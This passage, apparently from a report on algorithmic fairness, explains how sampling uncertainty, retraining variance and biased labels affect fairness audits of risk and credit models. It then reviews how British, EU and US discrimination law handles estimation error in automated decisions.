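This is also shrinkage, so it will hide part of the problem if the tool really does treat group B unusually badly. Even so, *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) reports that a regression across subgroups gives more accurate estimates than analysing each one separately. The paper also tests whether a harmless factor could explain the differences.

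Intersectional groups, such as Black women over 45, combine several characteristics and are often tiny. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, propose a test that changes with the amount of data. It compares a group with everyone else, using four counts: favourable and unfavourable predictions inside the group, and the same two outside it. If every count is at least 30, they calculate a conventional interval. Otherwise they use a Bayesian method:

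1. Add one to each count, which represents a prior that favours no particular result.
2. Draw many sets of plausible probabilities from the resulting distribution.
3. Calculate the gap for each set, and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

In either case, an interval that excludes zero counts as a violation. For the court's tool, where the smallest count is nine, the Bayesian method gives an interval of about −0.5 to +21 points. Unlike a hierarchical model, this method doesn't use data from similar groups. It adds one to each count, which moves the estimate of B's rate slightly towards 50%, from 18% to 19%, instead of lowering it to 13.5%.

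Ferrara and colleagues also calculate when a group is too small for their test to detect a disadvantage. If a model refuses half of all applicants, the test detects a disadvantage in a group of ten only if the model refuses at least nine of them. If it refuses 90% of all applicants, the test can't detect a disadvantage in a group of fewer than 35, even if the model refuses every member.

One study compared a statistical test for gaps in approval rates with a fixed rule that reports any gap above 10 points, using 20 random splits of the COMPAS and Adult data. For one small COMPAS group, the fixed rule reported a violation in about half the splits, while the test reported none. For a large Adult group, the fixed rule missed a gap that was under 10 points but too consistent to be chance. The test improves on the fixed rule for both groups, but with enough data it will report gaps too small to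 matter. Testing many groups also produces false alarms. The COMPAS data allow 36 combinations of race, age group and sex, and at the 5% level about two would appear to show a violation even if none existed.

### How fairness varies when the model is retrained

All these intervals describe one finished model. A developer who promises to keep a model within a fairness limit also has to consider how much the model would change with different training data.

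Panero, Wit and Scutari (2026), in *The Role of Uncertainty in Assessing the Fairness of Machine Learning Models*, study models trained to stay within such a limit. They split each prediction into a part that depends on sensitive attributes, *S*, such as race and sex, and a part that depends on whatever in the other features is uncorrelated with them, *U*. Unfairness is the first part's share of the variance:

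unfairness = Var(*S*α) / (Var(*S*α) + Var(*U*β)) ≤ *r*.

The coefficients α and β are the model's weights on each part, and the analyst chooses the limit *r*. Setting *r* to 0 makes predictions uncorrelated with the sensitive attributes, and setting it to 1 imposes no constraint. For yes-or-no outcomes, the limit applies to a similar measure based on how well the model fits the data.

Their first method is a nested bootstrap:

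1. Draw a bootstrap sample from the data and split it into a training part and a validation part.
2. Draw another bootstrap sample from the training part and train a model on it that meets the limit.
3. Measure that model's unfairness and accuracy on the validation part.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, then repeat the whole procedure with new samples.

The result is a distribution of unfairness values instead of a single figure. The outer samples reflect differences between datasets, and the inner ones reflect how much the estimated coefficients vary.

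Their second method is Bayesian. It starts with a prior that pulls the coefficients of the sensitive attributes towards zero, just strongly enough for the best single estimate to meet the limit. They then draw 200 sets of coefficients that are plausible given the data and calculate the unfairness of each.

In simulations with 100 or 500 people, the best estimate met the limit on unfairness, but more than half of the plausible models could exceed it. Some were 50% more unfair than the limit allowed. The spread in unfairness among these models narrowed with more data and widened when the sensitive attributes were more strongly correlated with the other features.

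Panero and colleagues then used records of 20,800 American law students to predict undergraduate grades, and records of 5,855 defendants in the COMPAS data to predict reoffending. In both datasets, the bootstrap estimates centred close to the chosen limit, and some exceeded it. The estimates for the students were precise enough to distinguish models trained with neighbouring limits. For the defendants, the intervals for limits of 0.2 and 0.5 overlapped, so the estimates were too imprecise to distinguish the stricter model from the looser one. Some groups defined by race and sex in the COMPAS data contained only two people.

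They conclude that compliance is probabilistic, so a developer who wants to be reasonably sure of meeting a limit must aim below it. If the limit were 0.10 and unfairness varied around its target with a standard deviation of 0.02, the developer would have to aim for about 0.067 to have a 95% chance of complying.

A regulator checking whether a training procedure usually produces compliant models needs the bootstrap, while an analyst checking whether one particular model complies needs the Bayesian distribution. For the coefficients of the sensitive attributes, a bias-corrected bootstrap gave better coverage than the ordinary bootstrap in linear regression but worse coverage in logistic regression. The unfairness measure is closer to statistical parity than to an error-rate gap, so the results don't show how much error-rate gaps would vary.

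### When the test labels are biased

None of these intervals accounts for wrong labels. If police are less likely to arrest white people who reoffend, some white defendants whom a tool correctly rated high-risk will count as false positives. In *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020) use sensitivity analysis to calculate how much label bias would change a conclusion.

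They call people who reoffended without being caught "hidden recidivists", and let α be their share of all white defendants (unrelated to the coefficients above). For simplicity, they assume that nobody was wrongly arrested and that the records of Black defendants are correct. One can also read α as how much larger the hidden share is among white defendants than among Black defendants.

COMPAS had a recorded false positive rate of 23% and a false negative rate of 48% for white defendants. Suppose, in round numbers, that 400 of 1,000 white defendants were later arrested, and that another 120 reoffended without being arrested. Those 120 people are 12% of the white defendants (α = 0.12), the share of undetected reoffenders at which both races would have reoffended equally often. The true error rates then depend on how COMPAS rated those 120 people.

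| Hidden recidivists rated high-risk | True false positive rate | True false negative rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29% | 60% |
| 48 of 120 | 19% | 51% |
| All 120 | 4% | 37% |

Because Black defendants had more recorded false positives and fewer false negatives, both gaps widen in the middle row, while in each of the other rows one gap narrows and the other widens. Fogliato and colleagues prove that, given COMPAS's recorded rates and label bias of this kind, the true gaps can't both be smaller than the recorded ones. For most ways of distributing the hidden recidivists, the disparities were larger than recorded. This weakens the argument that COMPAS's unequal error rates only reflect different rates of reoffending.

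It also weakens the calibration defence of COMPAS. If 4% of white defendants were hidden recidivists, the scores might fail a calibration test, depending on who they were. At 7%, the scores might fail however the hidden recidivists were distributed. Another test compared the races at each of the ten score levels. There, 20 hidden recidivists were enough to make the scores fail if all 20 had a score of 8. If no more than a tenth could be hidden at any level, 30 were needed.

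Label bias can also make a fair tool look unfair. A tool the researchers built from Pennsylvania sentencing records appeared to overestimate white offenders' risk, but an α of 0.03 could explain the discrepancy. By the score-level test, the tool would be calibrated if 6.9% of the white offenders who reoffended had escaped arrest and their scores had a particular distribution.

These are mostly extreme cases that the data can't rule out, not estimates of what probably happened. The bounds can be very wide. COMPAS had a measured AUC of 0.69 for white defendants, but at an α of 0.12 the true AUC could be anywhere from 0.51 to 0.84. Narrowing the range requires evidence from outside the records. Fogliato and colleagues cite surveys in which white people were at least as likely as Black people to use or sell drugs, although Black people were more than twice as likely to be arrested for drug offences.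 The limited evidence on violent crime suggests a much smaller racial difference in enforcement, so a plausible α depends on the offence.

*The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) extends this approach to other kinds of data bias and warns that unrealistic assumptions can create a false sense of security. Direct checks are better where possible. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) describes an audit that looks for label errors concentrated in one group and doesn't need the correct labels. The audit detects these errors less reliably when the model it uses has learned them too, but a small set of labels known to be correct can confirm the bias.

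Missing information about group membership causes another error that ordinary intervals leave out. A bank may know its applicants' savings and occupations but not their ethnicity, while a census records occupation and ethnicity but not savings. Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues (*Beyond Internal Data*, 2025) search for every combined distribution that fits both sources and calculate the fairness measure for each. In 25,000 simulated cases with three yes-or-no variables, the resulting range always included the true value. The average over the range was much less reliable. For the ratio of the two groups' approval rates, its errors had a standard deviation of 0.41, which could easily make a fair model look seriously unfair.

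### How an assessor should decide

In *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026) test whether a gap exceeds a tolerance chosen in advance, because few assessors need to know whether it is exactly zero. They calculate a lower confidence bound on the gap. If the bound is above the tolerance, the assessor can declare a violation. If the bound is positive but within the tolerance, there is evidence of a disparity but not of a violation. If it is zero, the data don't establish a disparity.

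The table applies this reasoning to the court's tool, with a tolerance of 5 points and a measured gap of 8 points. Each bound has 95% confidence, and group A always has 1,000 people.

| People in group B | Lower bound | Upper bound | What the data establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | −1 | 17 | Neither a disparity nor compliance |
| 500 | 4.8 | 11.2 | A disparity, but not a violation |
| 1,000 | 5.5 | 10.5 | A violation |

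With 50 people, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. The tool passes if the assessor must prove a violation, because the lower bound is below 5, but fails if the developer must prove compliance, because the upper bound is above 5.

Under the first rule, a developer benefits from testing few members of a small group, because a wide interval makes the tool less likely to fail. The second rule gives the developer a reason to find more test cases, but it can block good tools. With 50 people in group B, a tool with no true gap would fail more than half the time. The developer would need nearly 300 people in that group to have an 80% chance of proving that such a tool complied. Requiring the developer to prove compliance therefore makes most sense when errors do serious harm and the developer can get more test cases.

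Tang and colleagues propose one test for certifying violations and another for early screening. The certifying test limits false alarms, because wrongly declaring a violation may harm the organisation. The screening test allows more false alarms near the tolerance so that it misses fewer real problems. An assessor could sensibly use the screening test to decide which tools to investigate and the certifying test to decide which to penalise.

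False alarms can harm the public too. Lum and colleagues note that retraining a model to remove an imaginary disparity may make it less accurate for every group. A missed violation leaves the disadvantaged group to bear the errors. If *P* is the probability of a violation, acting has the lower expected cost when

*P* × (cost of a missed violation) > (1 − *P*) × (cost of a false alarm).

For the court's tool with 50 people in group B, the probability of a gap above 5 points is about 77% under Ferrara and colleagues' prior. The assessor should then act even if a missed violation is only a third as bad as a false alarm. With the hierarchical estimate, the probability is about 32%, and a missed violation would have to be about twice as bad as a false alarm to justify acting. An assessor who uses this rule should show how the decision changes with the prior.

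The harm each kind of error causes also determines which error rate to test. Roy and colleagues prioritize missed cases in sepsis, because each hour's delay in treating septic shock is associated with a fall in survival of about 7.6%. When a model predicts death in hospital, false positives matter too, since they could lead doctors to discuss ending treatment with the families of patients who would have survived.

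*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) recommends that assessors treat a group too small to test as unresolved, rather than pass or fail the tool for that group. In its simulations, the test detected a 15-point gap in about 9% of runs with five people and 95% of runs with 120. For an unresolved group, the assessor can collect more data, pool similar groups or examine how the tool works, including which features it uses and how they relate to the protected characteristic.

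Published evaluations rarely give enough information to make these judgements. In *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026) found that 21 of 28 fairness evaluations of hiring tools reported no measure of variability. They also reanalysed a test in which a language model ranked the CVs of equally qualified Black and white men. The lower selection rate averaged 0.763 times the higher one, with a narrow interval of 0.759 to 0.768. But lowering the cut-off for this ratio from 0.8 to 0.67 reduced the share of cases that counted as discriminatory from 55% to 21%, so the choice of cut-off mattered far more than sampling error.

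A useful report would therefore state:

- the number of people behind each error rate, such as the 50 without a later arrest, as well as the size of each group;
- the measured gaps with their intervals, and the smallest gap the test was likely to detect, which is about 17 points for the court's tool;
- the tolerance, the reason for choosing it and how other reasonable choices would change the result;
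- every group and measure tested, because Ferrara and colleagues warn that auditors could hide bias by reporting only favourable ones;
- where the labels and group memberships came from, and how much label bias would reverse the conclusion.

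## How discrimination law treats estimation error

Liability under British, EU and US discrimination law depends on how decisions affect a protected group and whether the organisation can justify them. None of these laws sets a maximum gap in error rates, so showing that a model makes more errors about one group does not by itself prove a breach.

### Direct and indirect discrimination in Britain

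The Equality Act 2010 prohibits direct and indirect discrimination in settings such as employment, public functions and services to the public, including lending.

Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic. A bank that deducted points from everyone in group B would discriminate directly, and neither good motives nor proof that group B defaulted more often would be a defence. Sargeant and Magnusson explain that deleting group membership from the data may not help, because British courts treat a feature that corresponds exactly to a protected characteristic as equivalent to it. Pregnancy, for example, is an exact proxy for being female. There are narrow exceptions, such as the one that lets lenders use age to price risk. Insurers could also use sex until 2012, but the European Court of Justice overturned that exception even though insurers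 had statistics to support their prices.

Indirect discrimination, by contrast, results from a neutral rule that disadvantages a protected group and that the organisation can't justify. Suppose a shop hires only people tall enough to reach its high shelves. A woman who challenges the rule has to show that it disadvantages women, but she doesn't have to show why. The shop must then show that the rule is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. Getting goods off the shelves is a legitimate aim, but the rule is hard to justify as proportionate if staff could use a stepladder instead.

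Protecting loan repayment is a legitimate aim for a bank. The bank would still have to show that its model was an appropriate way to do this, that no less discriminatory alternative was reasonably available, and that its need outweighed the harm to group B. If it could have corrected its estimates by checking 100 loan records, it would probably struggle to show that it needed to use the uncorrected ones.

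### Responsibility for estimation error

Sargeant and Magnusson note that the law accepts some real differences between people as grounds for treating them differently. For example, a lender may refuse someone who is likely to default. But a model only estimates that likelihood, and the estimate depends on the developer's choices of data, labels, features and method. Sargeant and Magnusson conclude that the developer is legally responsible for uncertainty due to estimation and modelling, whereas aleatoric uncertainty reflects a real underlying risk.

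Courts are unlikely to hold developers liable for every harmful error. If an estimation disparity were large enough to have discriminatory effects, the developer's intentions would not matter, and a court would examine what the developer had done to test for the disparity and reduce it.

They express the goal as conditional estimation parity,

E[ε | x_p, x_l] = E[ε | x_l],

where ε is the estimation error, x_p is group membership and x_l stands for the legitimate features, such as income and debts. Among people with the same legitimate features, the average estimation error should be the same in every group. A feature is legitimate if it would belong in a true model of the outcome. Hair length may reveal a borrower's sex, but it is unlikely to affect repayment. A postcode may be legitimate for pricing flood insurance and not for choosing university students.

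Suppose 800 applicants from group A and 200 from group B have the same income and debts.

| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average estimated chance of repaying | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| Average true chance of repaying | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Average estimation error | 0 | −0.15 | 0.15 |

The average error over all 1,000 applicants is −0.03, so the model departs from parity by 0.12 for group B and 0.03 for group A. To achieve conditional estimation parity, the bank must remove the 0.15 gap in errors but can leave the 0.10 gap in true chances. Equalising the estimates by raising group B's to 0.80 would overstate that group's chance of repaying by 0.10. Sargeant and Magnusson warn that forcing parity where the groups truly differ could harm the protected group. If the true chances were equal, equalising the errors would also equalise the estimates.

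The condition compares averages, so errors in opposite directions can cancel out. Suppose the bank estimates a chance of 0.45 for everyone with a certain thin credit file. In group A, each of these applicants has a true chance of 0.45. In group B, half have a true chance of 0.65 and half 0.25. The average error is zero in both groups, so the model satisfies the condition. But the bank's threshold is 0.5, so it wrongly refuses half of these applicants in group B and none in group A.

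Sargeant and Magnusson propose a similar test for labels, which measures the distance between the probability of the recorded outcome and the probability of the true one. If the average distance differs between groups with the same legitimate features, using the label may be discriminatory. If officers mislabel only group B's repaid loans, the label fails the test. But the distance doesn't show which way the label is wrong, so a label that overstated group A's probability of repayment by 0.10 and understated group B's by 0.10 would pass.

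### A Finnish credit decision

Sargeant and Magnusson knew of no reported British judgment on comparable algorithmic discrimination when they published their paper in June 2025, so they applied their framework to a decision from Finland, where the law is similar. A bank had refused a man credit for online purchases. Its scoring system awarded points according to how common bad credit records were among people of the same sex, first language, age group and place of residence. The bank did not ask about his income or finances.

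In a case before Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal, a bank's credit scoring system scored Finnish speakers below Swedish speakers and men below women. The applicant, a man, would have received the credit if he had been a woman. The Tribunal accepted that assessing creditworthiness was a legitimate aim but held that the bank's method was disproportionate. It said the bank should have considered the applicant's own income, debts, assets and employment. The Tribunal prohibited the practice and backed its order with a conditional fine.

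The Tribunal found no legitimate difference in creditworthiness between the language groups. Sargeant and Magnusson therefore attribute the difference in scores to estimation error, so the system violated conditional estimation parity.

The treatment of sex is harder to fit into a statistical definition. Women probably had fewer recorded credit problems, since the bank based its points on them. Sargeant and Magnusson nevertheless exclude sex from the true model because the law forbids lenders to use it. In that part of the analysis, the "true" probability depends partly on what the law permits a lender to consider, so more data could not establish it.

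### Testing for an error that nobody can observe

Sargeant and Magnusson acknowledge that nobody observes the true model. This makes it impossible to measure one applicant's estimation error, but conditional estimation parity concerns averages, which are easier to check. If the bank correctly records outcomes for a representative group of borrowers, their repayment rate estimates their average true chance of repaying. The bank can subtract that rate from its average estimate for the group to approximate the group's average estimation error.

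Suppose the lender lends to 20 people from group B with the file in the table above, and 14 repay. Their repayment rate is 0.70 and the average estimate was 0.55, so the measured error is −0.15. The 95% interval runs from about −0.35 to +0.05. Because it includes zero, the lender can't rule out that the model is accurate. With 200 borrowers and the same repayment rate, the interval would run from about −0.21 to −0.09, which excludes zero.

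This check can mislead the bank if it lends only to applicants it already favours, or if its officers mislabel repaid loans.

The same problem affects other definitions. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021) note in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* that computer scientists define algorithmic discrimination as treating equally qualified people differently. In a bail decision, a defendant's qualification is how they would behave if released, which the court can't observe for anyone it detains.

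Sargeant and Magnusson suggest that a court can act as an "oracle" by reasoning about what a sound decision process would have done. The court's ruling can settle which differences are lawful, but it doesn't provide missing evidence about repayment.

To claim that a bank's model indirectly discriminates, a claimant needs enough evidence that it disadvantages a protected group, but doesn't have to measure its estimation error. The burden of proof then shifts to the bank, which has the records and must justify the model. But a rejected applicant normally sees only the decision on their own application, so even the initial evidence may be hard to obtain.

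### When irreducible uncertainty disadvantages a group

*From Estimation to Discrimination* (Sargeant, 2026) argues for broader liability than the 2025 paper does. Sargeant argues that design choices introduce epistemic uncertainty, which can cause both direct and indirect discrimination. Aleatoric uncertainty reflects a risk outside the model, but Sargeant argues that it may still introduce a form of indirect discrimination unique to probabilistic systems.

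For example, the bank that knew every applicant's chance of repaying applied a neutral rule, approving only strong files, but it turned away a larger share of good borrowers in group B than in group A. A claimant need not prove the reason for that disadvantage. The bank could answer that lending to people with a 0.4 chance of repaying would lose money. Noise would then be part of the bank's justification, but it would not prevent the claim from being heard. This differs from the moral argument for leaving unavoidable errors out of a fairness test altogether.

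The 2025 paper and the 2026 article are closer than they appear. The 2025 paper already treats an error as estimation error if recording another feature, such as rent payments, would have prevented it. It also says only that true differences may sometimes be legitimate or justified. The two differ mainly over the randomness that would remain even if the bank knew everything relevant. The 2025 paper treats it as a general risk, while the 2026 article treats it as a possible source of liability.

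In their analysis of withheld predictions, Sargeant and colleagues argue that a discrimination claim is stronger if the disadvantage comes from poor calibration that the organisation could correct than if it comes from irreducible error.

### The extra duty on public bodies

British public authorities must also have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination. In *Bridges*, a 2020 case about live face recognition, the Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had breached this duty by failing to take reasonable steps to find out whether its software was biased by race or sex. The claimant did not have to prove that the software was biased.

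Sargeant and colleagues note that the duty applies when an authority buys a system and for as long as it uses the system. They think an authority that never asked its supplier about calibration within groups would be unlikely to meet the standard. A police force with too few test cases from a group therefore can't treat the lack of evidence as reassurance. Private lenders have no equivalent duty to investigate.

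Data protection law also constrains private lenders less than it used to. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 permits most fully automated decisions by default, subject to safeguards such as the right to contest them. Its main restriction is on decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. Sargeant and colleagues conclude that this change makes the Equality Act more important.

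### Data duties under the EU's AI Act

EU law also prohibits direct and indirect discrimination, in terms similar to Britain's. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) finds that these rules cover many discriminatory effects of AI, but that enforcement is difficult because indirect discrimination can remain hidden. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds duties for high-risk systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness or select job applicants, and these duties don't depend on a victim bringing a claim.

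Article 10 requires the developers of these systems to:

- use data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors;
- ensure that the data have suitable statistical properties for the groups on whom people will use the system;
- record their assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure;
- examine the data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to detect, prevent and reduce them;
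- identify gaps in the data and work out how to address them.

These duties cover more than sampling. The bank could call its data representative if group B's share of the loans matched its share of the population, but it would still have to consider whether having only 100 loans from group B was a gap in the data. The duty to examine bias also applies when officers mislabel repaid loans. The developer of a health algorithm like the one that predicted costs would have to state and defend the assumption that costs measure patients' need for care.

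Other articles require developers to tell users, where appropriate, how well a system performs for particular groups. If a system keeps learning after release, developers must also reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence its future inputs, as happens when a bank retrains only on the borrowers it approved. The 2024 text also lets developers process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias in high-risk systems.

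None of these requirements specifies how many records are enough or how large a gap is acceptable. A system can also comply with the Act and still have considerable error, because the Act qualifies several duties with words such as "sufficiently" and "appropriate".

The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems are not yet in force. They were due to apply to credit scoring, hiring and similar uses from 2 August 2026. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that Regulation 2026/1744 moved the date to 2 December 2027 but left the data governance obligations for these uses unchanged. For high-risk AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates, the date is August 2028. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, also gives 2028 as the year the Act will take full effect.

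The delay came from the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that the Parliament adopted in June 2026. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and argues that the amendments mostly postponed them without fixing them. In the meantime, existing discrimination and data protection laws remain the main protection for someone a credit model misjudges.

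### Disparate impact in the United States

The closest US equivalent of indirect discrimination is disparate impact. The Supreme Court recognised it in employment law in 1971, in *Griggs v. Duke Power*, and Congress wrote it into statute in 1991. In 2015 the Court confirmed that it also applies under the Fair Housing Act. The Constitution prohibits only intentional discrimination, so disparate impact claims depend on statutes.

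Under Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act, a claim has three steps:

1. The claimant shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact on a protected group.
2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. Even if the employer succeeds, the claimant can win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refuses to adopt.

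The first step concerns outcomes, so the claimant doesn't have to show that the model's estimates were wrong. Their quality matters when the employer defends them. In *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975), the Supreme Court rejected a company's evidence that its tests predicted job performance, partly because the company had measured performance by supervisors' subjective rankings under a vague standard. A developer who trains a hiring model on managers' past ratings could face the same objection.

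Kim and Eisler (2026), in *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage*, argue that this framework suits algorithms better than it suits human decision-makers. An algorithm is one identifiable practice that an expert can rerun with altered inputs, whereas thousands of managers may each discriminate in a different way. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a man said he had applied for over 100 jobs through Workday's platform and been rejected for all of them. In 2025, a federal court described the company's AI recommendation system as a "unified policy" and gave preliminary approval for a nationwide collective action.

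Kim and Eisler think claims are rare because applicants lack information. Many don't know that an algorithm assessed them, and they can't see results for whole groups. Kim and Eisler propose testing systems with fictitious applicants, requiring outcomes to be reported by group, and giving regulators a right to obtain aggregate results. These measures would expose large disparities, though for small groups the uncertainty intervals might still be too wide to support a claim.

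Algorithms also make the third step more practical. Because many models can be about equally accurate, a claimant or developer can search for one with a smaller disparity. Kim and Eisler's examples are removing a feature, choosing a simpler model and retraining on more representative data. Retraining would help group B if scarce data caused the errors, but not if the new records had the same biased labels.

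A search can also find an alternative that only looks better. Suppose the true gap in false-positive rates is 8 points for each of 20 models, and each measured gap has a standard error of 5.5 points. If the measurement errors were independent, the lowest measured gap would typically be about −2 points, so that model would appear to favour group B slightly. The effect would usually be smaller in practice, because measurement errors tend to be correlated when models are tested on the same people. A developer should still test the chosen model on new cases.

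### The federal retreat

The federal government has turned against disparate impact since 2025. Banks, Charles and colleagues, in *Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World*, describe four main steps:

- In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to eliminate disparate impact liability as far as possible, and to explore overriding state protections.
- In December 2025, the Justice Department repealed its disparate impact rule for organisations that receive federal funds.
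- On 9 June 2026, the department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, declared the employment agency's guidance on disparate impact unconstitutional.
- On 12 June 2026, the same office concluded that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act creates no disparate impact liability at all.

The repeal in December 2025 affected the only remaining means of enforcing disparate impact rules in federally funded programmes, because a 2001 Supreme Court decision had already stopped individuals from suing over disparate impact. The employment statute still provides for disparate impact, and claimants can sue without the government. Kim and Eisler point out that a later administration can overrule the Office of Legal Counsel's opinions. *When Machines Discriminate*, from a civil rights organisation, argues that disparate impact remains the law and that states and private claimants should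 enforce it. Someone refused an ordinary loan is in a weaker position than a job applicant, because the government now denies that the credit statute covers disparate impact claims.

Banks and colleagues see a more lasting threat in the Supreme Court's view that the Constitution requires governments to be colour-blind. In *Louisiana v. Callais*, decided in April 2026, the Court narrowed the Voting Rights Act's protection against discriminatory results and put more weight on present-day intentional discrimination. Banks and colleagues fear that similar reasoning could endanger even voluntary efforts to choose a model because it produces smaller racial disparities. Kim and Eisler are more optimistic. They expect disparate impact to survive most easily as a way of uncovering hidden discrimination, and think algorithms make it better suited to that purpose.

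### What developers have to do about thin data and suspect labels

The table applies these rules to a developer who has few records of a group or doubts that group's labels. Some entries are inferences from general legal tests, because few courts have ruled on models built from such data.

| Regime | Few records of a group | Suspect labels |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, private lender | No general duty to investigate, but if the model disadvantages the group, the lender must justify not collecting more data or using another method | Justify the label as a measure of the real outcome, and explain why a better one was not reasonably available |
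| Britain, public authority | Make reasonable enquiries about bias before buying the system and while using it | Ask how the supplier chose and checked the labels |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses from 2 December 2027 | Identify the gap, work out how to address it, and use sufficiently representative data | State what the label measures, examine it for bias and reduce any bias found |
| US employment law | No specific data duty, but a claimant may propose retraining on more representative data | Show that the label reflects job performance, or risk losing to a better alternative |
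| US credit law | The federal government recognises no disparate impact claim, though intentional discrimination remains illegal | The same |

Correcting estimates can also create legal risk. Suppose a British bank has good evidence that its estimates for group B are 0.15 too low, so it adds 0.15 to each. This may make the estimates more accurate, but a refused applicant from group A could complain that someone from group B with the same original estimate got a loan. British law has no general defence of justification for direct discrimination, and Sargeant and Magnusson found no British legal guidance on using protected characteristics in automated decisions. In the United States, choosing a model because of its results by race could provoke the constitutional challenge that Banks and colleagues fear.

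Correcting the labels or recording better features for everyone is probably safer where possible. The bank can then retrain the model and apply one rule to both groups. It would still need to know who belongs to group B in order to check whether the errors had become more equal.
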